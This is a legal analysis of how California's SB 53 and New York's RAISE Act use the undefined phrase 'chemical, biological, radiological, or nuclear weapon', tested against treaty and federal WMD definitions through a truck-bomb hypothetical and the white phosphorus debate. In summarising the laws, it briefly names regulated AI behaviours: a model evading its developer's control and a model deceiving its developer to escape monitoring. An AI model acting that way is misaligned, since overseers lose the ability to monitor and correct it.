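# "Chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, compared with federal definitions of weapons of mass destruction

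## The phrase in the two state laws and what depends on it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Both require developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to notify a state office of serious incidents. Under both laws, one source of catastrophic risk is a model that gives "expert-level assistance" to someone creating or releasing a "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" (officials often shorten the four adjectives to CBRN). Neither legislature defined this phrase, and federal law has several definitions of the related term "weapon of mass destruction", some of which include ordinary bombs. Whether AI help with a conventional bomb or a firebomb counts under the state laws therefore depends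 on how one reads the phrase.

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the December text with a new article that follows California's wording closely, and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

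Both laws cover only "frontier models", which are broad, adaptable AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic AI research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

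### Catastrophic risk, element by element

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added California's definition to the Business and Professions Code as section 22757.11(c). The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) gives New York's definition, section 1420(3) of the General Business Law, in the same words apart from typographical differences such as "fifty" for "50".

The definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer can owe duties before anyone is hurt. The risk must come from the developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, so even a model that is never released can pose such a risk. Neither law explains how likely a harm must be for the risk to be material, or who must be able to foresee it.

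The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This causation test is looser than sole cause, and has to be, because a person also makes choices in any weapons case. Neither law specifies how large the contribution must be.

The harm must reach one of two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 41 would meet the first threshold. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.

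All of this must arise from "a single incident". A series of small attacks would presumably not qualify, even if the total number of victims passed 50, unless a court treated the series as one incident.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things. The weapons clause covers expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The autonomous-conduct clause covers a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The remaining item is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". (The summary by Pozza and colleagues attaches a further condition to this last item, that the evasion show materially increased catastrophic risk. In the enacted text those words belong to a different definition, the one for critical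 safety incidents.)

A risk must meet separate requirements for scale and type of conduct. A poison-gas attack that could hurt only a dozen people is not a catastrophic risk. A bombing that could kill 500 people is large enough, but it counts only if the model's part in it fits one of the three descriptions.

Three exclusions then narrow what is left:

- Information that a model outputs, if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The wording protects information, and it is less obvious that it protects advice fitted to one person's plan, supplies and mistakes.
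- Lawful activity of the federal government.
- Harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

None of these depends on the kind of weapon. If the facts supported it, a developer could invoke the public-information exclusion for a nerve agent just as it could for a pipe bomb.

### Four adjectives and a noun without definitions

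California's act defines twelve terms for its main chapter and New York's defines sixteen, but neither defines "chemical", "biological", "radiological", "nuclear", "weapon" or "expert-level assistance". Neither act's weapons clause refers to a federal statute, a treaty or the state's own criminal code, any of which would have settled the phrase's meaning.

California enacted the phrase twice. The whistleblower provisions are in the Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which Public.Law reproduces in *Labor Code section 1107*. That definition has the same weapons clause but applies to any "foundation model" of a frontier developer, without the computing threshold, so an employee's protection can extend to a smaller model that the publication duties do not cover. The four adjectives are also undefined there.

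In practice, developers will be the first to decide what the phrase means, because they write the risk frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to build their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. Independent auditors may also have to interpret the phrase. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, will create a framework for third-party audits of AI systems' compliance with state law, according to CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

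An official clarification would be easier to get in New York. The RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services and authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the law, and those rules might clarify the weapons clause. Starting in 2028, the office must also use a yearly report to recommend any changes to the law that it thinks necessary. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only to recognize equivalent federal reporting standards. The California Department of Technology must review definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

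On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts and recommend wider changes within two months. The proposals include broadening the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control events such as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Random Lengths News reported in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). None of the listed proposals concerns the weapons clause.

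### What a developer owes, and what lapses

Both laws require developers to plan, publish, report and tell the truth. Neither forbids a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk or makes the developer pay damages for the resulting deaths. The table compares the main duties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
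| Published risk framework | Large frontier developers; yearly review | Same |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
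| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The framework is defined as a set of protocols for managing such risks. A large developer must describe in it the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, and how all of these affect its decision to deploy. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If conventional explosives fall outside the weapons clause, a developer can leave bomb-making help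 out of its thresholds, tests and summaries and still comply, as long as no other part of the definition applies.

The rule against false statements is limited in the same way. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed its model refused all requests about explosives would break this rule only if the claim concerned catastrophic risk or misdescribed how a large developer was carrying out its framework. Other laws on deception could still apply, since both acts leave existing obligations in place.

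Incident reporting depends only partly on the definition. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, so the meaning of the weapons clause can decide whether the developer must report it. The term also covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its outputs) and loss of control of a model, where either leads to death or bodily injury. These count whatever weapon is involved, and one injury is enough. The last type of incident is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

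California's whistleblower chapter bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and must report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An employee who wins a suit can recover attorney's fees, and once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the term to this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The weapons clause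 could further limit protection for a safety tester worried about explosives. If it doesn't cover bombs, and no other clause applies, she cannot rely on the protection for reports of catastrophic danger. She would need to point to a violation of SB 53 or rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which the chapter leaves intact.

The civil penalties in the table apply to large frontier developers that make a forbidden statement or fail to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow their own framework. Each state's attorney general brings the case. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but these penalties do not apply to them.

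A developer may choose to cover explosives in its framework, but it is uncertain whether a state could then fine it for ignoring that part. Both laws penalize a developer for failing to follow its own frontier AI framework, but both define the framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. A company could therefore argue that its pages on conventional bombs were never legally part of the framework.

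Some duties do not depend on how the phrase is interpreted. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, its intended uses and restrictions on its use. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false information in it goes uncorrected.

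### Explosives, incendiaries and the truck bomb

A high explosive is a substance that detonates, and it does harm mainly through blast and flying fragments. An incendiary weapon, such as a firebomb, is designed mainly to set fire to objects or burn people. Both release energy through chemical reactions, but neither depends on poisoning to do harm.

Suppose a man planning an attack asks a frontier model for help with a truck bomb. The model gives him advice that he would otherwise have needed an expert for and could not have found in similar form elsewhere. He builds the bomb, and it kills 60 people. The developer's own tests had shown before release that the model would give this kind of help.

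Nearly every element of catastrophic risk is then present. The danger was foreseeable and material, the model contributed materially to the deaths, more than 50 people died in a single incident, and the model gave expert-level assistance in creating a weapon. No exclusion applies. The autonomous-conduct clause fits poorly, because a person planned and carried out the attack and the model did not evade anyone's control. An ordinary truck bomb is plainly not biological, radiological or nuclear, so the result depends on whether it is a "chemical" weapon.

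If it is, the developer must report the deaths to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. Once the RAISE Act is in force, the developer must also report them to New York's new office within 72 hours if that law covers the model. If it is not, the developer does not have to file either report. If the same model had helped the same man release a nerve agent that killed 60 people, the developer would have to file both.

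## "Chemical weapon": harm by toxicity, not by blast or fire

Whether the truck bomb that killed 60 people counts under the state laws depends on what makes a weapon "chemical". The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that the United States has joined, gives the fullest legal definition and bans chemical weapons in all circumstances. Congress copied most of that definition into federal criminal law in 1998. Under both texts, a chemical weapon harms people by poisoning them, so on the ordinary reading high explosives and incendiaries don't qualify.

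That reading has two weaknesses. The federal statute, read literally, could cover some explosives used by private attackers, and an older sense of "chemical warfare" included fire and smoke.

### What the Convention counts as a chemical weapon

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, implements the Convention and publishes its text. Article II divides "chemical weapon" into three parts:

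- Toxic chemicals and their precursors, which are the chemicals that react to produce them. These count unless the holder intends them for a purpose that the Convention permits, and their types and quantities fit that purpose.
- Munitions and devices "specifically designed" to kill or harm through the toxic properties of those chemicals, which they release when someone uses them.
- Equipment specifically designed for direct use with such munitions and devices.

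Each part is a chemical weapon by itself. A drum of nerve agent counts even if its owner has no shell to put it in, and so does an empty shell built to carry nerve agent.

All three parts depend on the term "toxic chemical". Article II defines it as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Most of this definition is broad. It sets no minimum dose or length of exposure, and it covers chemicals regardless of their origin. The three schedules in the Convention's annex list particular chemicals for verification, so a poison missing from them can still be a toxic chemical.

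The definition is narrower about how the harm happens, because the chemical must act on life processes. Article II does not explain that phrase, but OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives examples. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the nervous system needs. Blood agents stop cells from using oxygen, and choking agents make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard poison cells, causing blisters that look like severe burns. A flamethrower can cause similar wounds, but it is not a chemical weapon because it injures by heat.

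Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone makes, keeps or uses it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, covers new poisons that a fixed list of war gases would miss, without banning chemicals that have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, is on the OPCW's list of choking agents but also disinfects drinking water. A waterworks can lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine, but the cylinder becomes a chemical weapon if someone steals it to gas a crowd. Because quantity matters, a person who keeps tonnes of a poison cannot justify it by citing a hobby that needs a few grams.

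Article II permits peaceful purposes (such as industry, farming and medicine), protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and some military purposes. The military exception matters most for explosives. It covers purposes that have no connection with the use of chemical weapons and are "not dependent on the use of the toxic properties of chemicals" in warfare. Armies keep many toxic substances, such as fuels, and the ban does not cover them as long as the army does not rely on their toxicity to fight.

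Tear gas is a borderline case. The Convention has a separate term, "riot control agent", for chemicals that irritate the senses or disable people for a short time, and it bars their use as a method of warfare but lets police use them. According to *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* (Christensen 2016), most states and legal experts think these agents are also toxic chemicals, whereas the United States has argued that they form a separate category. The disagreement is about how mild or brief a chemical's effect on the body can be and still count as toxic, so it doesn't support counting weapons that work by force or heat as chemical weapons.

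### The federal crime

Sections 229 to 229F of title 18 make the Convention's ban part of federal criminal law. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011), they forbid anyone from knowingly producing, acquiring, possessing, using or threatening to use a chemical weapon, or assisting another person "in any way" to do so. A court can impose a prison sentence of any length, and if the offender's action kills someone, the penalty is death or life imprisonment.

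Section 229F defines "chemical weapon" in the same three parts as the treaty, and it defines "toxic chemical" in almost the same words. Congress made larger changes to the permitted purposes, as the table shows.

| Permitted purpose | Convention, Article II | 18 U.S.C. 229F |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Industry, agriculture, research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or other peaceful purposes | Any peaceful purpose related to those activities or to another activity |
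| Protective | Direct protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons | Same |
| Military | No connection with the use of chemical weapons, and no dependence on toxicity | A purpose "of the United States" that meets either condition |
| Law enforcement | Includes domestic riot control | Includes riot control and capital punishment |

A separate provision protects individual self-defense devices such as pepper spray.

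The military row uses "either" because section 229F joins the two conditions with "or", while the treaty joins them with "and". The "or" looks like a drafting slip, since Congress kept the "and" in a parallel definition in title 22 of the Code, which the federal publishing service GovInfo reproduces. Congress has not corrected it. The notes to the current U.S. Code's *Definitions* list only one amendment, a 2006 change to which vessels count as American.

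The words "of the United States" matter more here because they limit the exception to the U.S. government's purposes. Even a private bomber who believes his cause is just cannot use it.

### A high explosive, step by step

*The Use of White Phosphorus Munitions by U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* (Fidler, 2005) reduces the Convention's definition to two questions. Is the substance a toxic chemical or a precursor of one? If so, did someone use it for a purpose the Convention prohibits? The same questions apply to the truck bomb.

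The bomb kills by physical force, not toxicity. When a high explosive detonates, it turns into hot gas so quickly that the pressure crushes people and buildings and throws fragments outward. A steel fragment does the same damage whatever substance set it moving, so blast is not a "chemical action on life processes".

The substance itself is harder to classify. A toxic chemical is one that "can" cause harm by acting on life processes, and some high explosives can poison people who handle or swallow them. These explosives fit the literal definition even if they never poison anyone, as do many solvents and fuels.

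The part of the definition on munitions is easier to apply. The bomber designed his device to explode, not to harm anyone through toxic properties, and a successful explosion consumes most of the charge. The device is therefore not a chemical weapon, and neither is any equipment he made to go with it.

The chemical itself could still count as a weapon, depending on its holder's purpose. An army's artillery shell full of a poisonous explosive falls under the exception because it serves a military purpose that does not depend on poisoning anyone. The truck bomber has no such exception under section 229F, because murder is not a peaceful, protective or law-enforcement purpose and his attack is not a military purpose of the United States. Read literally, the statute could therefore make a poisonous explosive a chemical weapon because he meant to kill people with it, even though he meant to kill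 them by blast.

A court would probably reject this argument. It would make an arsonist's can of gasoline a chemical weapon, since gasoline is poisonous and arson is not a permitted purpose. It would also make the separate rule on munitions largely redundant, because a bomb with a toxic filling would count whether or not anyone had designed it to poison. The military exception suggests that the drafters saw reliance on toxicity as the dividing line. The OPCW likewise describes a chemical weapon, in plain terms, as a chemical used to cause intentional death or harm "through its toxic properties". *Bond v. United States* (2014) also shows that the Supreme Court will not always read section 229 as broadly as its words allow.

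Still, someone could argue from the literal text of section 229F that explosives are "chemical" weapons. That argument is stronger against a private bomber than against a soldier, since the person making it could say that Congress wrote no exception for the bomber.

The rule on precursors does not turn a bomb's ingredients into chemical weapons either. A precursor is any chemical that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, which covers many common industrial substances and might include an ingredient of an explosive. But whether a precursor counts as a weapon depends on the holder's purpose, not on whether a chemist could have used it to make a poison, and a bomber who wants an explosion does not plan to make one.

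### Fumes from a blast or a fire

Explosions and fires also give off poisonous gases, such as carbon monoxide. Some bombing victims, particularly in enclosed spaces, may die from breathing them. Those deaths are caused by a chemical acting on life processes.

Christensen uses the example of burning wood. All smoke is toxic if there is enough of it, and wood smoke can kill, but people do not generally call a wood fire a chemical weapon. A weapon designed to poison soldiers with carbon monoxide would be a chemical weapon, even though any wood fire produces the same gas, because the weapon's maker chose the gas in order to poison people.

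The treaty's wording supports this. A munition counts only if it was "specifically designed" to do harm through toxicity, and a military purpose loses its protection only if it is connected with the use of chemical weapons or dependent on toxic properties. One test is whether the attack would still have worked as planned if the fumes had been harmless. The truck bomb would still have killed people, while a device that fills a room with carbon monoxide would have had no effect.

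A bomb therefore doesn't become a chemical weapon just because the attacker foresees that it will produce poisonous fumes. Any experienced soldier knows that shells produce unpleasant gases. If that knowledge were enough, every army would break the Convention whenever it fired artillery, and the military exception would be useless. Deliberately adding a poison to a bomb is different, because the attacker has then designed the bomb to release it.

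An autopsy alone therefore cannot show whether a weapon was chemical. A person might die from smoke after an ordinary bombing, or from the bursting charge of a gas shell. Investigators would also need evidence of the weapon's design and the attacker's plan. If a court applied this test to the state AI laws, the attacker's conversation with the model could be some of the best evidence, since it might record which effect he wanted.

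### Incendiaries and the "chemical reaction"

Incendiary weapons need separate treatment, partly because their own legal definition includes the word "chemical". Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people through flame or heat "produced by a chemical reaction of a substance delivered on the target". Protocol III entered into force on December 2, 1983, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons*.

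The last phrase does not make firebombs chemical weapons. An incendiary's chemical reaction makes heat, which burns the victim, while the chemical in a chemical weapon acts directly on the victim's body. If a chemical reaction anywhere in the process were enough, a rifle would be a chemical weapon, because burning powder drives the bullet.

*Incendiary Weapons*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), uses slightly wider language that covers respiratory injury as well as burns. Respiratory injury is closer to the harm a choking agent does, but it still comes from flame or heat.

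Protocol III also excludes two groups of munitions from its definition of incendiary weapons (Overheid.nl, 1987). The first has only incidental incendiary effects and includes tracers, illuminants and smoke munitions. The second combines blast, penetration or fragmentation with an additional incendiary effect, as some explosive bombs do. A high-explosive bomb that also starts fires may therefore fall outside the definition. A Molotov cocktail fits it well, although the Protocol regulates the conduct of states in war and does not make the thrower a criminal.

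Treating incendiaries as chemical weapons is also hard to reconcile with the treaties that govern them. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties even to possess chemical weapons. Protocol III restricts the use of incendiaries without banning them. It forbids attacks on civilians with them, limits their use against military targets among civilians, with a stricter rule for weapons dropped from the air, and protects forests and other plant cover. As Christensen notes, it does not prohibit using them against enemy soldiers. If every incendiary were a chemical weapon, a country that had joined both treaties would be following rules on how to use weapons it could not lawfully possess.

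### White phosphorus

White phosphorus is the hardest case because it both burns and poisons. It is a waxy solid that catches fire in air and gives off thick white smoke. Armies use it to hide troops, mark targets, light battlefields and start fires. Christensen collects medical evidence that it causes both chemical and heat burns, and that the body can absorb it through a wound, damaging the kidneys, liver and heart. Its smoke also severely irritates the airways.

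Lawyers disagree about whether Protocol III covers white phosphorus. Ibbotson and Shang (2025) argue that it does not, because white phosphorus is mainly meant for smoke and illumination and its incendiary effects are incidental. Human Rights Watch's *Assessing the Problem* (2021) accepts that the definition excludes white phosphorus munitions designed for smokescreens or signalling, but calls this a loophole because they burn people just as cruelly as the weapons it covers.

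Christensen classifies white phosphorus munitions by their main purpose, which is more precise than applying one rule to the whole substance. A munition designed mainly to start fires is an incendiary weapon, while one designed mainly to make smoke is not. Many munitions do both, and the Protocol does not specify who decides which function is primary. He argues that the manufacturer's label cannot be decisive. He suggests considering whether armies would have bought and distributed the munition as widely if it could not start fires. If not, its incendiary effect should count as a primary function.

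The Chemical Weapons Convention raises a different question, which is whether white phosphorus is a toxic chemical. A fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists states that, according to the Convention's schedules, it is neither a toxic chemical nor a precursor. This oversimplifies the issue, because the schedules do not list every toxic chemical. Christensen concludes that both white phosphorus and its smoke are toxic chemicals under Article II. Fidler is less sure, and thinks the critical question is whether the harm from a munition's fire and smoke is a "chemical action on life processes."

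The dispute became public because of the battle of Fallujah, in Iraq, in November 2004. The U.S. government first said its troops had fired phosphorus shells only to light up enemy positions. Officials repeated this account after an Italian television documentary in November 2005 accused the troops of using the shells as chemical weapons. They had to withdraw it when an article that U.S. officers had written for the magazine *Field Artillery* came to light. The officers described firing white phosphorus at insurgents in trenches and holes to drive them out, then killing them with high explosive.

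Peter Kaiser, a spokesman for the OPCW, said that month that the Convention does not forbid military uses of white phosphorus that do not require or intend to use its toxic properties, such as producing smoke to hide troop movements. In the remarks, which Christensen quotes, he said the use is prohibited if someone "specifically intended" the toxic or caustic properties as a weapon.

Democracy Now! (2005), an American news programme, quoted only the end of this explanation, that chemicals which harm people through their toxic properties are chemical weapons. It put the quotation after a statement that experts considered such attacks illegal. Without the rest of the explanation, Kaiser seems to be saying that the troops in Fallujah used chemical weapons. His full statement was conditional, and he did not say that the troops had met the condition.

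In November 2019, OPCW director-general Fernando Arias went further when he answered allegations that Turkey had used white phosphorus in northeast Syria. According to Daily Sabah's *Turkish military did not use chemical weapons in Syria, OPCW says* (2019), he told reporters that white phosphorus "does not fall under the chemical weapons convention" and that its chemical character prevents its use as a chemical weapon. This is hard to reconcile with Kaiser's statement or with the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical can become a chemical weapon if someone means to poison people with it. Arias was speaking to the press about one set of allegations, and the report, in a Turkish newspaper, gives no legal reasoning. Kaiser's explanation follows the text of Article II much more closely. Both officials agreed that the ordinary uses of white phosphorus are not chemical warfare,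 and Arias explicitly included its use as an incendiary.

Scholars still disagree about the use in Fallujah. According to Christensen, some lawyers think that driving insurgents out of cover did not depend on toxicity, while others think it did. He agrees with the second group, relying partly on a Pentagon spokesman's remark that the "combined effects of the fire and smoke" forced fighters out. Fidler finds the accusation difficult to sustain, because the troops appear to have relied on fire and he sees no sign that they intended to poison anyone.

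Fidler's argument is stronger. Christensen concedes that the smoke did not have to be toxic for the tactic to work, unless "temporary incapacitation" is read very broadly. Fire, fear and being unable to see through thick smoke could each make a soldier leave a trench. But if evidence emerged that soldiers had chosen white phosphorus for its poisonous smoke, the result under Article II would change.

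Christensen and Fidler disagree, but both ask whether a weapon relies on toxicity, and neither argues that burning people makes a weapon chemical. The controversy therefore supports a narrow exception for incendiaries used as poisons, but gives little support to the claim that firebombs in general are chemical weapons.

### The older sense of "chemical warfare"

The best evidence for a wider meaning of "chemical weapon" comes from military history. In the Second World War, the U.S. Army's Chemical Warfare Service was responsible for incendiary bombs, flamethrowers and smoke as well as poison gas. Soldiers of that period considered fire part of chemical warfare because chemical troops and chemical factories supplied it. Some general dictionaries still include incendiary mixtures and smoke in their definitions of "chemical warfare".

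Looser usage also survived in government after the war. Fidler notes that press coverage of Fallujah included accounts of U.S. intelligence reports on Saddam Hussein's use of "white phosphorus chemical weapons" against Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War. The phrase embarrassed the United States in 2005 because officials were then denying that white phosphorus was a chemical weapon. It is weak evidence of legal meaning, since an intelligence report describes what people saw or alleged, and its writer does not have to apply a treaty definition.

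Official international usage had centred on poison for decades by then. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". In 1969, Secretary-General U Thant published *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use*, a United Nations report by fourteen experts. Its discussion of chemical weapons covers nerve agents, blister agents, tear gases, toxins and drugs that affect the mind, and an annex gives the toxicities of lethal agents. None of its headings concerns incendiaries or smoke. The headings do not define "chemical weapon", but they show what the experts thought they had to cover. U Thant did want governments to read the 1925 ban broadly, and he gave tear gas as his example.

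The World Health Organization's *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004), the second edition of a 1970 report, has a similar scope. It organizes its account of exposure by how an agent enters the body, such as through the lungs, skin or digestive system. Its foreword mentions poison gas in the Iran-Iraq War and the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground.

The change to a toxicity-based definition was therefore gradual. The UN's 1969 expert report already covered toxic agents. In 1980, Protocol III put incendiaries into a treaty on conventional weapons, separate from poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplied a binding definition in 1993, and Congress adopted it for federal crimes in 1998. California and New York wrote their weapons clauses more than 25 years later.

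The older usage also concerns the phrase "chemical warfare", which appears in neither state law; both refer to a "chemical" weapon. A military service can reasonably group smoke, flame and gas together because the same specialists handle them, without anyone thinking that a smokescreen is a chemical weapon. Even the broadest historical sense added only incendiaries and smoke to gas. Ordnance troops and the artillery handled high explosives, so a lawyer who relied on the old usage might be able to include a firebomb but would have no basis for including a truck bomb.

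## "Weapon of mass destruction" in federal law: definitions with and without explosives

Federal prosecutors could charge the truck bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) even if his bomb is not a chemical weapon, because the main federal statute on such attacks counts ordinary bombs, grenades and firebombs as WMD. Other federal definitions leave out conventional explosives or include them only if they could cause mass casualties.

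The government has never settled on one definition. In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, Carus (2012) counted more than 50 official or semi-official definitions, although the publisher's abstract gives the number as more than 40. The table compares the main federal definitions.

| Definition | Where it applies | Explosives and incendiaries | Toxic chemicals | Minimum scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
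| 18 U.S.C. 2332a(c)(2) | Criminal prosecutions | Every "destructive device" | Weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure with them | None |
| 50 U.S.C. 1801(p) | Foreign-intelligence surveillance; also borrowed for homeland security | Only devices meant for, or capable of, a mass-casualty incident | Weapons meant to harm a significant number of people, or capable of it | Yes, for every item |
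| 50 U.S.C. 2302 | Emergency preparedness and nonproliferation programs | None | Weapons or devices meant to harm a significant number of people, or capable of it | Yes |
| Defense Department dictionary | Military planning | None since 2009 | "Chemical" weapons, with no further detail in the entry | High order of destruction or mass casualties |

A pipe bomb that could hurt only one or two people is a WMD under section 2332a but not under the other three definitions. The truck bomb that killed 60 people meets both section 2332a and the surveillance-law definition. A device that could release enough nerve agent to kill a crowd meets all four.

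Both definitions that include explosives list toxic chemicals separately. A bomb can therefore be a WMD under federal law without being a chemical weapon. The weapons clauses in the state AI laws don't use the term WMD, so they don't cover a bomb just because it is a WMD under federal law.

### The federal crime of using a WMD

Section 2332a, the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction*, makes it a crime to use a WMD without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. It applies to attacks on people or property inside the United States that have a specified link to interstate or foreign commerce. It also covers attacks on Americans abroad, on U.S. government property anywhere, and on a foreign government's property in the United States. A separate provision covers Americans who use a WMD outside the country. The court can impose a prison sentence of any length,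 or death if the attack kills someone.

The definition of a WMD has four items:

- any destructive device, as section 921 of title 18 defines it;
- any weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic or poisonous chemicals or their precursors;
- any weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector (an organism or molecule that can carry an agent to a victim);
- any weapon designed to release radiation or radioactivity at a level dangerous to human life.

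Despite the word "mass", none of these requires that a weapon harm many people, or even be able to. The section does not require a terrorist motive either.

Read literally, section 229F can be argued to make a bomber's poisonous explosive a chemical weapon. That argument is much harder to make under the chemical item in section 2332a, because the designer or user must intend to cause death or injury "through" the release, dissemination or impact of toxic or poisonous chemicals. A bomber who relies on blast does not intend to injure people that way, even if his explosive is poisonous. "Impact" is better read as the chemicals' toxic effect than as physical force, because the adjectives "toxic or poisonous" would be pointless if being struck by the chemicals were enough.

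### What counts as a destructive device

Congress wrote the definition of "destructive device" for the Gun Control Act of 1968, a firearms law, and borrowed it for section 2332a a quarter of a century later. This helps to explain why it includes weapons that few people would associate with mass destruction. Section 921(a)(4) covers:

- an explosive, incendiary or poison-gas bomb, grenade or mine;
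- a rocket with more than four ounces of propellant;
- a missile with an explosive or incendiary charge of more than a quarter of an ounce;
- any device similar to these;
- a weapon that fires a projectile through a barrel with a bore of more than half an inch, apart from shotguns and shells that the Attorney General finds particularly suitable for sport;
- a combination of parts designed or intended for converting something into one of these devices, if a person could readily assemble the device from them.

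The size thresholds are low (a quarter of an ounce is about seven grams), and bombs, grenades and mines have no threshold. The bore limit covers mortars and cannon, even those that fire solid shot, and would cover many common shotguns if there were no sporting exception. Because the definition also includes parts, a bomb can count as a destructive device before it is finished. A Molotov cocktail qualifies as an incendiary bomb, or at least as a similar device.

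The exceptions depend mostly on what a device is for. The definition excludes any device not designed or redesigned as a weapon, such as a charge for blasting rock. It also excludes weapons redesigned for signaling, pyrotechnics, line throwing, safety or similar purposes, along with certain surplus Army ordnance. The Attorney General can also exempt antiques, devices unlikely to be used as weapons, and rifles the owner intends to use only for sport, recreation or cultural purposes.

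Courts have disagreed about whether ordinary explosives meet the definition when someone intends to misuse them. In *United States v. Posnjak* (1972), the Second Circuit held that commercial dynamite was outside the nearly identical definition in the National Firearms Act, regardless of what the people dealing in it intended to do with it. Other courts have given more weight to intent, especially when a defendant built a bomb from everyday parts. The truck bomb would clearly qualify under either approach because its builder designed it as a weapon.

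An explosive substance alone is therefore not usually a destructive device, whereas a toxic chemical alone can be a chemical weapon.

### Small devices in court

Federal prosecutors have used section 2332a for very large attacks, including the Oklahoma City bombing, but courts have also applied it to devices that threatened only a few people. In *United States v. Mann* (2012), the Eighth Circuit upheld an Arkansas doctor's conviction for using a WMD, a booby trap with a single hand grenade that badly injured the chairman of the state medical board but killed nobody.

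In *United States v. Wise* (2000), the defendants emailed federal agencies, threatening to infect or poison officials and their families. Their plan relied on an altered cigarette lighter, and they never attacked anyone. The Fifth Circuit upheld convictions for threatening to use a WMD. The case came under the biological item, so it does not address explosives, but it shows that the section requires little in terms of scale.

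A defendant with a small bomb could make only a weak comparison to *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical-weapons statute to a minor local poisoning. The Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very general definition. Section 921 refers specifically to bombs and grenades, so a court has less room to exclude them.

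These cases are a poor guide to the state AI laws for the same reason. The grenade in *Mann* was a WMD because it was a destructive device, so the court did not need to decide whether it was chemical.
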